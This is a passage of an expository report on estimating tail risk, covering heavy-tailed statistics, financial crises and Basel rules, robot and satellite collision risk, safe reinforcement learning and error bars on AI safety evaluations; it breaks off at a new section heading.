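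Voitalov and colleagues object that real data never follow a pure power law. They accept any distribution whose tail eventually behaves like one, and they classify a network as power-law if estimates of ξ from three methods all exceed 1/4, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. By that standard, 49% of the undirected networks they examined qualify. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, argues that clearer terminology could remove much of the controversy, and the gap between 4% and 49% comes largely from the definitions.

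The standard version of these tests assumes independent observations and can reject a true power law when they are dependent. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, built an artificial series that follows an exact power law but in which each value depends on the one before. The test rejected the power law almost every time. They estimated that 100,000 such values were equivalent to only about 245 independent ones. When they corrected for dependence in four real data sets, three of the four laws that had been rejected using the full data became acceptable again. Some of that change reflects weaker evidence, because the correction reduces 59,555 earthquakes to about 75 effective observations, and Clauset and colleagues had found that even 100 are too few to separate a power law from an exponential.

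Choosing the threshold automatically can also add error. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, tested the method on pure Pareto data, where it is best to keep every observation. About a quarter of the time, the method discarded more than a quarter of the sample. Discarding data raised the typical error in the exponent by 37%. Nominal 95% intervals calculated without accounting for the choice of threshold missed the true exponent more than 8% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

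### What a sample cannot exclude

A simple count is enough to estimate the probability of events that are common in the sample. But if n draws contain no event, a probability as high as about 3/n is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. A tail model can extrapolate beyond the data only by assuming that the pattern in the few dozen most extreme observations continues.

Voitalov and colleagues construct a distribution whose heavy tail is usually missing from a sample of 1,000. On average, 9,998 of every 10,000 draws come from a uniform distribution between 1 and 2, and the other two come from a Pareto tail so heavy that the overall mean is infinite. A sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no draws from that tail, and the estimate of ξ then suggests that the distribution has an upper bound. They also give an example of the opposite error, in which a power law with an exponential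 cut-off at 500 looks like a pure power law until the sample is much larger than 500. They conclude that no test on a finite sample can establish whether a tail is eventually a power law, since the tail could always change beyond the largest observation.

Information from outside the sample can narrow the choice. A physical limit may cap the losses, or a known mechanism may suggest a family of distributions. Jones and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming a Gumbel-type tail, which leaves less to estimate but makes their forecasts depend on that assumption.

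### When bootstrap intervals fail

The bootstrap is a popular way to put an interval around an estimate without assuming a Gaussian. The analyst draws n values with replacement from the n observations, recalculates the estimate, repeats this many times, and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. No resample can contain a value larger than the observed maximum, and about 63% of resamples contain that maximum. The method therefore gives almost no information about how large the next record might be.

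The bootstrap also fails for the mean if the variance is infinite, as *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) notes, citing a 1987 proof by Athreya. In such data, one huge observation can account for much of the error in the average. A resample has a 37% chance of omitting that observation, a 37% chance of including it once, and a 26% chance of including it more than once, so the spread of the resampled means depends heavily on a single value. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because its largest value is larger too. According to *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025), the bootstrap distribution remains random even as the sample size goes to infinity, so two analysts with separate, enormous samples can get quite different intervals.

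When the tail exponent α is between 2 and 3, the variance is finite, but *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) shows that the bootstrap still underestimates how heavy the tail is and offers no improvement on the central limit theorem. The bound on the bootstrap's error shrinks as n^(1−α/2), so with α = 2.5, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Rare-event probabilities are even harder to estimate. In an experiment in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024), 95% bootstrap intervals came close to their stated coverage when the inputs were Gaussian, but when the inputs followed a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, the intervals contained the true probability far too rarely unless the sample had at least 10 million values.

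One remedy for the mean is to draw far fewer than n values in each resample, as *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) recommends for heavy-tailed data. The same paper finds that the ordinary bootstrap is valid for robust estimates of the centre, but these limit the influence of extreme losses, which are the ones a risk analyst cares about. Another remedy is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution above a threshold and draw the largest values from it, so that resamples can exceed the observed maximum. How far they exceed it depends on the fitted ξ, which in turn depends on the choice of threshold.

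## What did finance learn from assuming normal losses?

Finance has long compared Gaussian tail estimates with real losses, and some of the mismatches are enormous. In August 2007, a hedge fund run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained the loss by saying the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

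Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how long one would wait for extreme daily losses if losses were Gaussian. With 250 trading days a year, a loss of 5 standard deviations or more should occur about once in 14,000 years. The wait is 6.4 trillion years at 8 standard deviations, hundreds of times the age of the universe, and about 1.3 × 10^135 years at 25. Commentators at the time had put the wait for a 25-standard-deviation loss at 100,000 years.

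Real losses have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which makes 25-standard-deviation days more likely. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this defence because a probability a hundred orders of magnitude larger would still be practically zero. Their argument holds for a slightly heavier tail but not for a power law. Under a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, a 25-standard-deviation day comes about once in 300 years. Two in a row would still take some 20 million years if the days were independent, so a heavy tail alone can't account for several in a row. The model's standard deviation was more likely out of date. If it was too small by a factor of 10, these were 2.5-standard-deviation days, which even a Gaussian produces more than once a year.

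At least two partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, made a similar excuse, calling its losses a "10 sigma" event. Taleb uses Bayes' rule to treat such statements as evidence against the model. A loss of that size has a probability of about 8 × 10^−24 under a Gaussian and 0.0002 under the same Student-t. After one such day, someone who had thought the Gaussian a billion times more probable than the t should think the t more than 20 billion times more probable.

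In the earlier crash of October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on Black Monday and 30.7% over four trading days, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. The paper models daily losses with an exponential distribution whose average loss is 0.63%. Even under that distribution, a day like Black Monday would occur only once in more than 10 trillion years. The index had also fallen on each of the three previous trading days, by 3.8%, 2.4% and 4.6%, which suggests that daily price changes, usually nearly independent, had temporarily become dependent.

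### The Gaussian copula

Banks also used Gaussian models to estimate how often many borrowers would default together. They pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool, known as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The claims came in layers, or tranches, that absorbed losses in a fixed order. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical structure in which the senior tranche loses money only after 20% of the pool has defaulted. This protection let banks create a large tranche with the top rating, AAA, from a pool of mediocre loans.

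The value of a senior tranche therefore depends on joint defaults. A copula is a function that combines the distributions of separate quantities into a joint distribution, without changing the individual ones. In the standard Gaussian version, each borrower i has a score

Zᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

where M is a market factor common to all borrowers and eᵢ is specific to one of them. All of these are independent standard Gaussians. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match that borrower's probability of default. A single number, ρ, gives the correlation between any two scores.

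The weakness of this model is its tail dependence. Tail dependence is the probability that a loss Y exceeds its q-quantile given that another loss X exceeds its own, in the limit as q approaches 1. For the Gaussian copula, this limit is 0 for any correlation below 1. A Student-t copula multiplies all the scores by the same random factor, so a large value of that factor makes every score extreme at once. Its tail dependence is 2 · T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))), where ρ is the correlation and T is the distribution function of a Student-t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 3 and ρ = 0.3, the tail dependence is about 0.22.

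*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that zero tail dependence doesn't mean independence. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3, if one asset has a one-in-100 loss, the other has one too about 5.5% of the time. For one-in-a-million losses, the figure falls to 0.03%, which is still about 300 times the rate under independence.

The difference between copulas can also be large at moderate levels. Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 pairs from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, which has tail dependence. Each variable was Gaussian on its own, and the correlation was about 0.7 in both samples. Both values exceeded 2 standard deviations in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. Both exceeded 3 standard deviations in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

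Stocks fall together more often than the Gaussian copula implies, especially over short intervals. For US stock returns over 30 or 60 minutes, *A Copula Approach on the Dynamics of Statistical Dependencies* (2011) found stronger tail dependence than the Gaussian copula gives. Over longer intervals, the dependence was closer to the Gaussian case.

### Formula, inputs and incentives

According to the consultancy Fideres, an AAA rating on a CDO built from asset-backed securities, such as mortgage bonds, implied a lifetime default probability below 0.01%. Half of the CDOs of this kind that were issued in 2006 and rated AAA by Standard & Poor's defaulted. These defaults shared a cause, the fall in US house prices, so they are closer to one failed forecast than to many. The forecast was still unreasonable, because even a 10% chance of a housing slump in which half of these securities defaulted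 would have made their average default probability 5%, at least 500 times the implied figure.

Wrong inputs to the Gaussian copula can do as much damage as the formula itself, which journalists blamed. The table gives the probability that defaults exceed 20% of a very large pool, the level at which the senior tranche starts to lose money.

| Copula | Default probability of each loan | Correlation | Probability that the senior tranche loses money |
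|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 5% | 0.1 | 6.5% |
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.1 | 6.3% |
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.3 | 4.3% |

Replacing the Gaussian copula with the Student-t has about the same effect as doubling the loans' default probability. An analyst who used the better copula but took the default rate from the housing boom would still have badly underestimated the losses.

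Donnelly and Embrechts argue that misused mathematics was at most a partial cause of the crisis. Banks that sold their loans on had little reason to check the borrowers. Rating agencies advised clients on how to structure securities and then rated them. Many people believed that house prices could only rise, and few risk managers tested what would happen if they fell. Embrechts, a mathematician who works on these models, has a professional stake in the verdict, but he had also described the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence in a 1999 talk, so the weakness was public knowledge years before the crisis. Banks and rating agencies used the copula anyway because it was fast and needed only one correlation. Donnelly and Embrechts also fault the copula itself, and think many companies would have avoided the senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a different one.

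### From value-at-risk to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international forum of regulators, sets standards for the capital that banks hold against trading losses. Before the financial crisis, these standards relied on 99% value-at-risk. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, acknowledges in *Revised market risk framework* that they left banks with far too little capital. In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the committee proposed using 97.5% expected shortfall instead, because value-at-risk does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. The committee issued the final standard in January 2016.

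The committee chose the lower percentage to keep overall risk capture broadly similar, and it also expected more stable results. For a Gaussian with mean 0, the two measures nearly coincide, at 2.33 standard deviations for 99% value-at-risk and 2.34 for 97.5% expected shortfall. For a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, they are about 2.62 and 2.91, so the new measure requires 11% more capital. However, changing the measure improves a bank's estimate only if its model has a realistic tail. A bank that models its losses as Gaussian will report almost the same figure under either measure, even if its true losses follow the Student-t.

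Other parts of the reform depend less on the assumed shape of the loss distribution. The old rules had let banks estimate risk from current market conditions, which were calm before the crisis. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks must calibrate expected shortfall to the 12 months in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, using a record going back at least to 2007. If markets were three times as volatile in that year as they are now, this roughly triples the figure. Where a bank has too little data to model a risk, it must use a stress scenario. If it can't produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. The 2013 proposal also barred banks from using their own models for securitised products such as CDOs, because the committee doubted that those models could capture the risks.

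### Can anyone check an expected shortfall?

Critics often object that expected shortfall is harder to backtest, or check against later losses, than value-at-risk. A supervisor can test 99% value-at-risk by counting the days on which losses exceed it, which should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. To test 97.5% expected shortfall, the supervisor has to judge the average size of about six losses a year, and one extreme loss can dominate that average.

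Defenders of expected shortfall can reply that counting value-at-risk breaches is simple only because the count ignores how large the losses are. Statisticians have also developed tests for expected shortfall, including one in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) that doesn't need a value-at-risk forecast. In tests of this type, an imaginary gambler bets each day that the forecast is too low. If the forecast is adequate, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 10. A tenfold gain is therefore evidence against the forecast, and a supervisor can check for it every day without waiting for a fixed sample.

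Such tests still need a lot of data. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulated forecasters who used extreme value theory and underestimated risk at the 99% and 99.9% levels. Detecting even quite large underestimates usually took a large sample. The largest samples contained 6,000 observations, or 24 years of trading days, and the paper recommends using more. This applied when forecasters underestimated both value-at-risk and expected shortfall, so the older measure has the same problem in the far tail.

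### How much of the tail is changing volatility?

Part of the heavy tail in market returns comes from the alternation of calm and turbulent periods. The standard way to model this is GARCH, which updates the variance every day:

tomorrow's variance = ω + α · (today's surprise)² + β · today's variance

*Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family* (Lawford, 2026) fitted this model to 1,255 daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index from June 2021 to June 2026 and estimated α = 0.105 and β = 0.863. With these values, a surprise of 5 standard deviations on an otherwise average day nearly doubles the standard deviation forecast for the next day. A run of huge losses like the one in August 2007 would therefore look much less extraordinary after the first day, though the first day would still be a surprise.

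Dividing each return by its estimated standard deviation reduced the excess kurtosis from 6.54 to 1.56. By that measure, changing volatility accounted for about three quarters of the heavy tail. The one-in-1,000 loss changed much less. The next table shows this loss in units based on the spread of the middle half of the data.

| One-in-1,000 daily return | Raw returns | After removing changing volatility |
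|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | −3.24 | −3.12 |
| Student-t model | −5.51 | −4.05 |
| Observed | −4.82 | −4.70 |

The observed loss was about 1.5 times the Gaussian figure both before and after the adjustment. The Student-t distribution overstated the loss for the raw returns and understated it for the adjusted ones. In a sample this size, the observed loss depends on the one or two worst days, so it is a rough guide. The result contrasts with the one for kurtosis, plausibly because GARCH accounts for large losses within turbulent periods but not for sudden shocks in calm ones.

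The Gaussian often works well at ordinary risk levels once a model accounts for changing volatility. *Dynamic Conditional SKEPTIC* (2025) combined normal returns with a GARCH-type model and found that losses exceeded the 5% value-at-risk about as often as expected. But the same model's expected shortfall failed its test.

Heavier-tailed models don't always do better. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) tested forecasts of 97.5% expected shortfall over ten-day periods, using S&P 500 returns from 1991 to 2020. Losses exceeded the GARCH forecast 10 times with a normal distribution and 21 times with a skewed Student-t, although switching to the skewed Student-t improved the results of EGARCH, a related volatility model. Losses exceeded the forecast of a simple normal method without GARCH only 7 times, but that method failed a further test.

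*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* compared GARCH forecasts using normal and Student-t distributions for the NASDAQ stock index from 2005 to 2021. The new test reached the tenfold threshold after 363 trading days for both. Three existing tests needed 480 to 714 days to reject the normal forecasts and 541 to 942 to reject the Student-t forecasts. The Student-t forecasts may therefore have been somewhat more accurate, but they were still inadequate.

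### Tails without a daily record

These methods all depend on frequent losses. The NASDAQ comparison covers more than 4,000 trading days, and GARCH needs a new return every day to update its variance. Stress calibration needs a past crisis. No such data exist for AI catastrophes, so nobody can count breaches of a catastrophe forecast or choose the worst 12 months on record.

Banks face a milder version of this problem when they model defaults. The Basel Committee requires capital for default losses that should occur in only one year in 1,000, and says that standard backtesting can't directly validate a model at that level. Banks have to rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios, including events worse than any in the historical record. But they still estimate each borrower's default probability from at least five years of data and the correlations from at least ten. For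 an AI catastrophe, it isn't clear which smaller failures, if any, could replace those records.

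## When does a robot need more than a Gaussian forecast?

A robot needs more than a Gaussian forecast when an obstacle could be in one of several separate places, or when most of the danger comes from unlikely events. A Gaussian is often good enough for small errors in the robot's own movement, and other steps in the risk calculation can introduce more error than the Gaussian does.

Suppose a delivery robot is heading straight for a pedestrian who is about to step aside. The robot will hit the pedestrian if its route passes within half a metre of them. The pedestrian is equally likely to end up 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres around each position. This forecast is a mixture with two peaks. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 4 + 0.04 = 4.04, so the moment-matched Gaussian peaks straight ahead and has a standard deviation of 2.01 metres.

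| Robot's route | Collision probability, Gaussian | Collision probability, two-peaked forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.20 | Practically 0 |
| 2 metres to the right | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 4 metres to the right | 0.03 | Practically 0 |

If the robot has to choose between going straight, which is safe, and moving 2 metres to the right, where the pedestrian will be about half the time, a planner that uses the Gaussian will move right.

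A strict limit on risk would prevent this mistake. If the robot may take only routes with a collision probability below 1%, the Gaussian forecast rules out everything within about 5 metres of the centre, including all the dangerous routes. On a narrow pavement the robot would stop and wait, which is safe but slower than necessary, because any route within a metre of the centre would actually have met the limit.

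The limit gives no such protection when one peak is small. Suppose the pedestrian stays at the kerb with probability 98% and steps 2 metres out, into the robot's route, with probability 2%. The matched Gaussian now has a standard deviation of only 0.34 metres and gives a risk of about 1 in 90,000. The true risk is 1 in 50, so the robot would take a route with twice the permitted risk.

### Collision risk along a path

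Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), Janson, Schmerling and Pavone define the task as finding the optimal path on which the probability of a collision anywhere along it is at most α. With a Gaussian forecast, engineers can convert the limit into a minimum distance from an obstacle. If the robot's position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the obstacle is a flat wall, keeping the risk at one moment to 1% means staying 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.47 metres, away.

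*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about where the obstacles are from uncertainty about where the robot is. Janson and colleagues studied only the robot's errors, with known obstacles, and simulated robots whose errors really were Gaussian. The standard estimates of collision risk were still badly wrong because of how they combined the risks at different points.

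Those estimates calculate the risk at a series of waypoints. The additive method sums the risks, and the multiplicative method treats the waypoints as independent. Both count the same collision repeatedly, because a robot that has drifted into an obstacle at one waypoint has probably done so at the next too. For example, 100 waypoints with a risk of 0.2% each add up to 20%, but if a typical collision covers 20 waypoints, the real risk is 1%. Adding waypoints increases the overestimate, and the multiplicative estimate approaches 100% for every path as their number grows.

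On one two-dimensional obstacle course, the true risk was 1.01%. The additive method gave 22.67% and the multiplicative method gave 20.35%. A more careful method, which calculates each waypoint's risk given that the robot has survived so far, gave 2.04%. That method approximates the positions of the surviving robots with a Gaussian, and it can underestimate the risk. For a robot that steers by accelerating in three dimensions, it gave an average of 0.59% when the true average was 0.66%.

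Overestimates of this size may matter little if the errors are Gaussian. If an estimate is 20 times too high, the robot has to reduce its real risk to 0.05% to bring the estimate down to 1%. That takes about 40% more clearance from a single wall than a real risk of 1% would. If the errors followed a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, it would take nearly three times the clearance. In a tight space, even a small increase may close a gap and force a long detour or leave no route at all.

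Janson and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating whole trips and counting collisions. They use importance sampling, pushing the simulated robot towards nearby obstacles. Finding a path took about 2,000 to 3,000 simulated trips in total and roughly 5 to 10 seconds on one processor, not counting work done in advance. To estimate a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value, plain Monte Carlo would need about 38,000 trips for a single candidate path. The simulation also gives a standard error, which the other methods lack. But the method still relies on the noise model, and its importance sampling was designed for Gaussian noise.

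### The price of a worst-case guarantee

A planner can instead use Cantelli's inequality, which assumes nothing beyond the mean and variance. The table gives the clearance from a flat wall for a standard deviation of 0.2 metres.

| Assumption about the error | 1% limit | 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.47 m | 0.74 m |
| Symmetric, with a single peak | 0.94 m | 9.4 m |
| Only the mean and variance | 2.0 m | 20 m |

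At a 1% limit, the worst-case rule would have protected the pedestrian at the kerb. It requires a clearance of about 3.5 metres, so it rejects the route that the Gaussian wrongly accepted. But for the pedestrian who steps left or right, it requires 20 metres from the centre, so the robot would have to stop on almost any street. At a limit of 0.01%, the rule is impractical even for small errors in the robot's own position. Knowing that the pedestrian has two likely positions is far more useful here than a guarantee that holds for every possible shape of distribution.

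### When worse data make a collision look less likely

Poor data can make the calculated collision probability low, as Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) show in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. All these methods assume that a low probability is a sign of safety.

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, analysts estimate the distance between them at the closest point and usually describe the error with a Gaussian. The collision probability is the share of that Gaussian that lies within the satellites' combined radius. Suppose the combined radius is 5 metres and the estimated miss distance is 25 metres. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction, the collision probability is 0.6%. The probability peaks at 1.5% when the standard deviation is about 18 metres. Beyond that, the satellites look safer as the analyst's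 uncertainty grows, with the probability falling to 0.12% at a standard deviation of 100 metres and 0.002% at 800 metres.

This is called probability dilution. As the uncertainty grows, the same total probability covers a larger area, so less of it falls on the small region where the satellites collide. Any distribution that spreads over a wider area has this effect, not only a Gaussian. A robot predicting where pedestrians will be has the same problem. If its forecast were a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40 metres, every route would have a collision probability of 1% or less, even one aimed straight at the pedestrian's most likely position.

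A lower alarm threshold helps only if the position uncertainty isn't too large. A NASA team treated satellite encounters with a computed collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91% of real head-on collisions if the standard deviation of the position estimate were 10 times the satellites' combined radius, and 65% at 20 times. Above about 34 times, it would catch none, because even a best estimate of a direct hit gives a probability below the threshold. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is a standard deviation of about 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal.

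Balch and colleagues judge the method by how often it would warn of a collision that is actually coming. Its low probabilities may still be right on average, since most pairs of satellites with such poor data will miss each other. The paper also proves that when a continuous probability distribution describes uncertainty about a fixed quantity, some false statement about that quantity will almost always receive a high probability. In the proof, the false statement is that the quantity lies outside a tiny region around its true value. Most such statements are of no practical interest, and Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case. For two satellites on course to collide, the tiny region is the set of relative positions that count as a collision, so the false statement is that they will miss each other.

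The proposed remedy is to draw a region around each satellite's estimated position, extending 4 standard deviations in every direction, and to act whenever the two regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. If the errors are Gaussian, this caps the rate of undetected collisions at 0.23% of encounters, however poor the data. But it also produces more alarms. With a standard deviation of 100 metres for each satellite, operators would have to act on any estimated miss of less than about 800 metres, by moving a satellite or by tracking both more accurately.

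Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, also reject the usual collision probability. They assume that the miss distance is dangerously small and ask how unlikely it would then be for the data to make the encounter look safe. Imprecise data can't rule out a dangerously small distance, so the warning stays in place. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) keeps a probability-like description but assigns a positive probability to a single value, which it argues also avoids dilution.

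### Rare events on the road

A forecast can also fail because nobody included the event in it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argues that such surprises limit what road testing can achieve. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

- With 100 kinds of surprise, each kind occurs once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals every kind about 10 times, and with luck engineers fix them all.
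- With 100,000 kinds, each occurs once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Koopman uses "heavy tail" to mean that the risk is spread over very many rare kinds of event, none of which has to be unusually severe. The test produces about 1,000 surprises, with the same mean and variance, whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000. The total therefore can't show whether fixing bugs will help, but the number of repeats can. With 100 kinds, almost every surprise would be a repeat, while with 100,000 only about five would be.

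The calculation assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A better driving system might handle thousands of kinds that its developers never saw, in which case testing would achieve much more. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from observed events will help, but says a car also needs to recognise when it faces something new. His numbers are illustrative, and he doesn't estimate how many kinds of surprise occur on real roads.

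According to Tech Brew (2026), rare events, such as a person walking down the street with a disco ball, are still a barrier to the widespread adoption of driverless vehicles. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts that training will solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He points out that robotaxi companies already rely on remote human assistants when a car has low confidence. This works only if the car's confidence is low when it needs help, and he says that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly these situations. A power cut could also make many cars request help at once, which could overwhelm a company that staffs for the average number of calls.

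### Simulating crashes

Demonstrating safety by driving could take hundreds of millions of miles or more, and simulation can produce rare events much faster. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested automated driving systems on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a California motorway with five other vehicles. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during each run and estimated how often that time fell below a threshold.

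The simulations used the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling. The program simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous ones, and shifts the distribution of traffic towards them. It repeats this many times. The resulting traffic boxed in the test car, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo. Together with faster-than-real-time simulation, this made testing 10 to 300 times faster per processor than road driving. The gain in precision was smaller. For a system that didn't use cameras, the method estimated the probability of the rarest event from 100,000 runs as 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs had a standard error of 14 in a million. Precision did not improve for events with a probability of about one in 600.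 The search for dangerous traffic had also used 500,000 runs, and plain Monte Carlo would have been more precise with all 600,000 runs. The method was more efficient on a camera-based system, where the search took only 20,000 runs.

The larger uncertainty is in the model of ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks to imitate human drivers in motorway videos, then fitted a multivariate Gaussian to 404 of the networks' weights to represent the variety of drivers. If real drivers include a small, reckless group, this Gaussian may give them far too little probability, and a more efficient search would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, but argue that the search can find dangerous situations even if the model is inaccurate. That seems useful,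 because engineers can fix a fault without knowing exactly how often it would cause a crash.

### Gaussian costs in safe reinforcement learning

Robots that learn by trial and error usually have to keep the average harm they cause, such as damage or rule violations, within a set limit. The average is a poor measure of the tail. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives the example of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that causes no harm in 95% of runs and a lot in the rest.

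An earlier method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, limits the expected shortfall instead, and calculates it by treating the total cost of a run as Gaussian. For the worst 5% of runs, the expected shortfall is then the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. For two policies with an average cost of 1, the next table compares this Gaussian estimate with the true value and the highest value possible with the same mean and variance.

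| Policy | Worst runs averaged | Gaussian | Highest possible | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a cost of 20 | 5% | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1% chance of a cost of 1,000 | 5% | 66 | 139 | 20 |
| 0.1% chance of a cost of 1,000 | 0.1% | 107 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The Gaussian formula gives half the true shortfall for the first policy. For the second, it gives three times the true shortfall for the worst 5% of runs but only one-ninth of it for the worst 0.1%, so a designer can't assume that the formula errs in a particular direction. A worst-case formula never underestimates the shortfall, but it can give seven times the true value.

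Hou and colleagues instead train five critics, which are networks that predict future cost, and treat the spread of their predictions as Gaussian. The formula then reduces to a penalty equal to a fixed number times the standard deviation. A different tail shape would change only that fixed number, which the designer tunes anyway, so assuming a Gaussian does little harm to the penalty's size. But the penalty, like any standard deviation, is the same whether the outlying prediction is high or low. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can miss multiple peaks or heavy tails, and say that the penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

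One study trained each of seven methods five times on each of five simulated tasks, with an artificial cost that occasionally jumped. Of the 175 resulting policies, 18 met the cost budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. No other method had both a higher average reward and a lower average tail cost than the study's own method on any task. However, only 3 of the 30 comparisons favoured the study's method on both measures with 95% intervals.

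The experiment also included the researchers' own reproduction of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic and a method that predicts 32 quantiles of the cost. The quantile method had a lower tail cost than the reproduction on four of the five tasks. This is weak evidence that describing the cost distribution in more detail helps, because the two methods also learn in different ways. The quantile method had a higher tail cost than the five-critic method on three tasks.

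All these tail costs come from only 20 test runs per policy. The worst 5% of 20 runs is a single run, so the reported 95% expected shortfall is the largest cost observed, as Hou and colleagues point out. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs would be missing from all 20 runs 98% of the time.

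## How far can the error bars on a safety evaluation be trusted?

The usual error bars are reliable when a test produces dozens of independent failures, but not when it produces few or none, which is the result developers hope for. Better formulas fix this problem, but even a correct interval only estimates the average failure rate on questions like those in the test.

### From a count to an interval

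Suppose a test consists of n independent trials, and the model fails each one with the same unknown probability p. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, each result has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The observed failure rate r then has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. For large n, the central limit theorem makes r roughly Gaussian, so it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Since p is unknown, the usual method puts r in its place:

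r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

When a model fails 10 of 100 trials, the Gaussian approximation gives a 95% interval of 4% to 16% for its failure rate. With 1 failure, the interval runs from −1% to 3%, although a rate can't be negative. With no failures, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which, taken literally, would mean that 100 successes prove the model never fails.

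When an evaluation finds no failures, a sensible upper limit on the failure rate p is the rate at which that result would have only a 5% probability. The probability of 100 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so the exact one-sided 95% limit is 2.95%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the limit for n trials is roughly 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

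A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. It starts from a uniform prior, in which every failure rate p between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After x failures in n trials, the updated distribution for p is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). With no failures in 100 trials, 95% of the distribution's probability lies below 2.92%.

A test of 100 questions with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, which would produce about 30,000 failures in a million queries. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

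When none of n trial participants had a side effect, drug regulators use the rule of three, which puts an upper limit of 3/n on its rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is not an estimate of the rate. The limit can also be too low if the researchers missed cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies when a language model grades the answers in an AI evaluation. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

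*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends having people label a random sample of the answers and using their labels to correct the grader's bias. This works less well for rare failures. If 1% of answers are failures, a sample of 100 contains about one, too few to show how many the grader misses.

### Miles without a death

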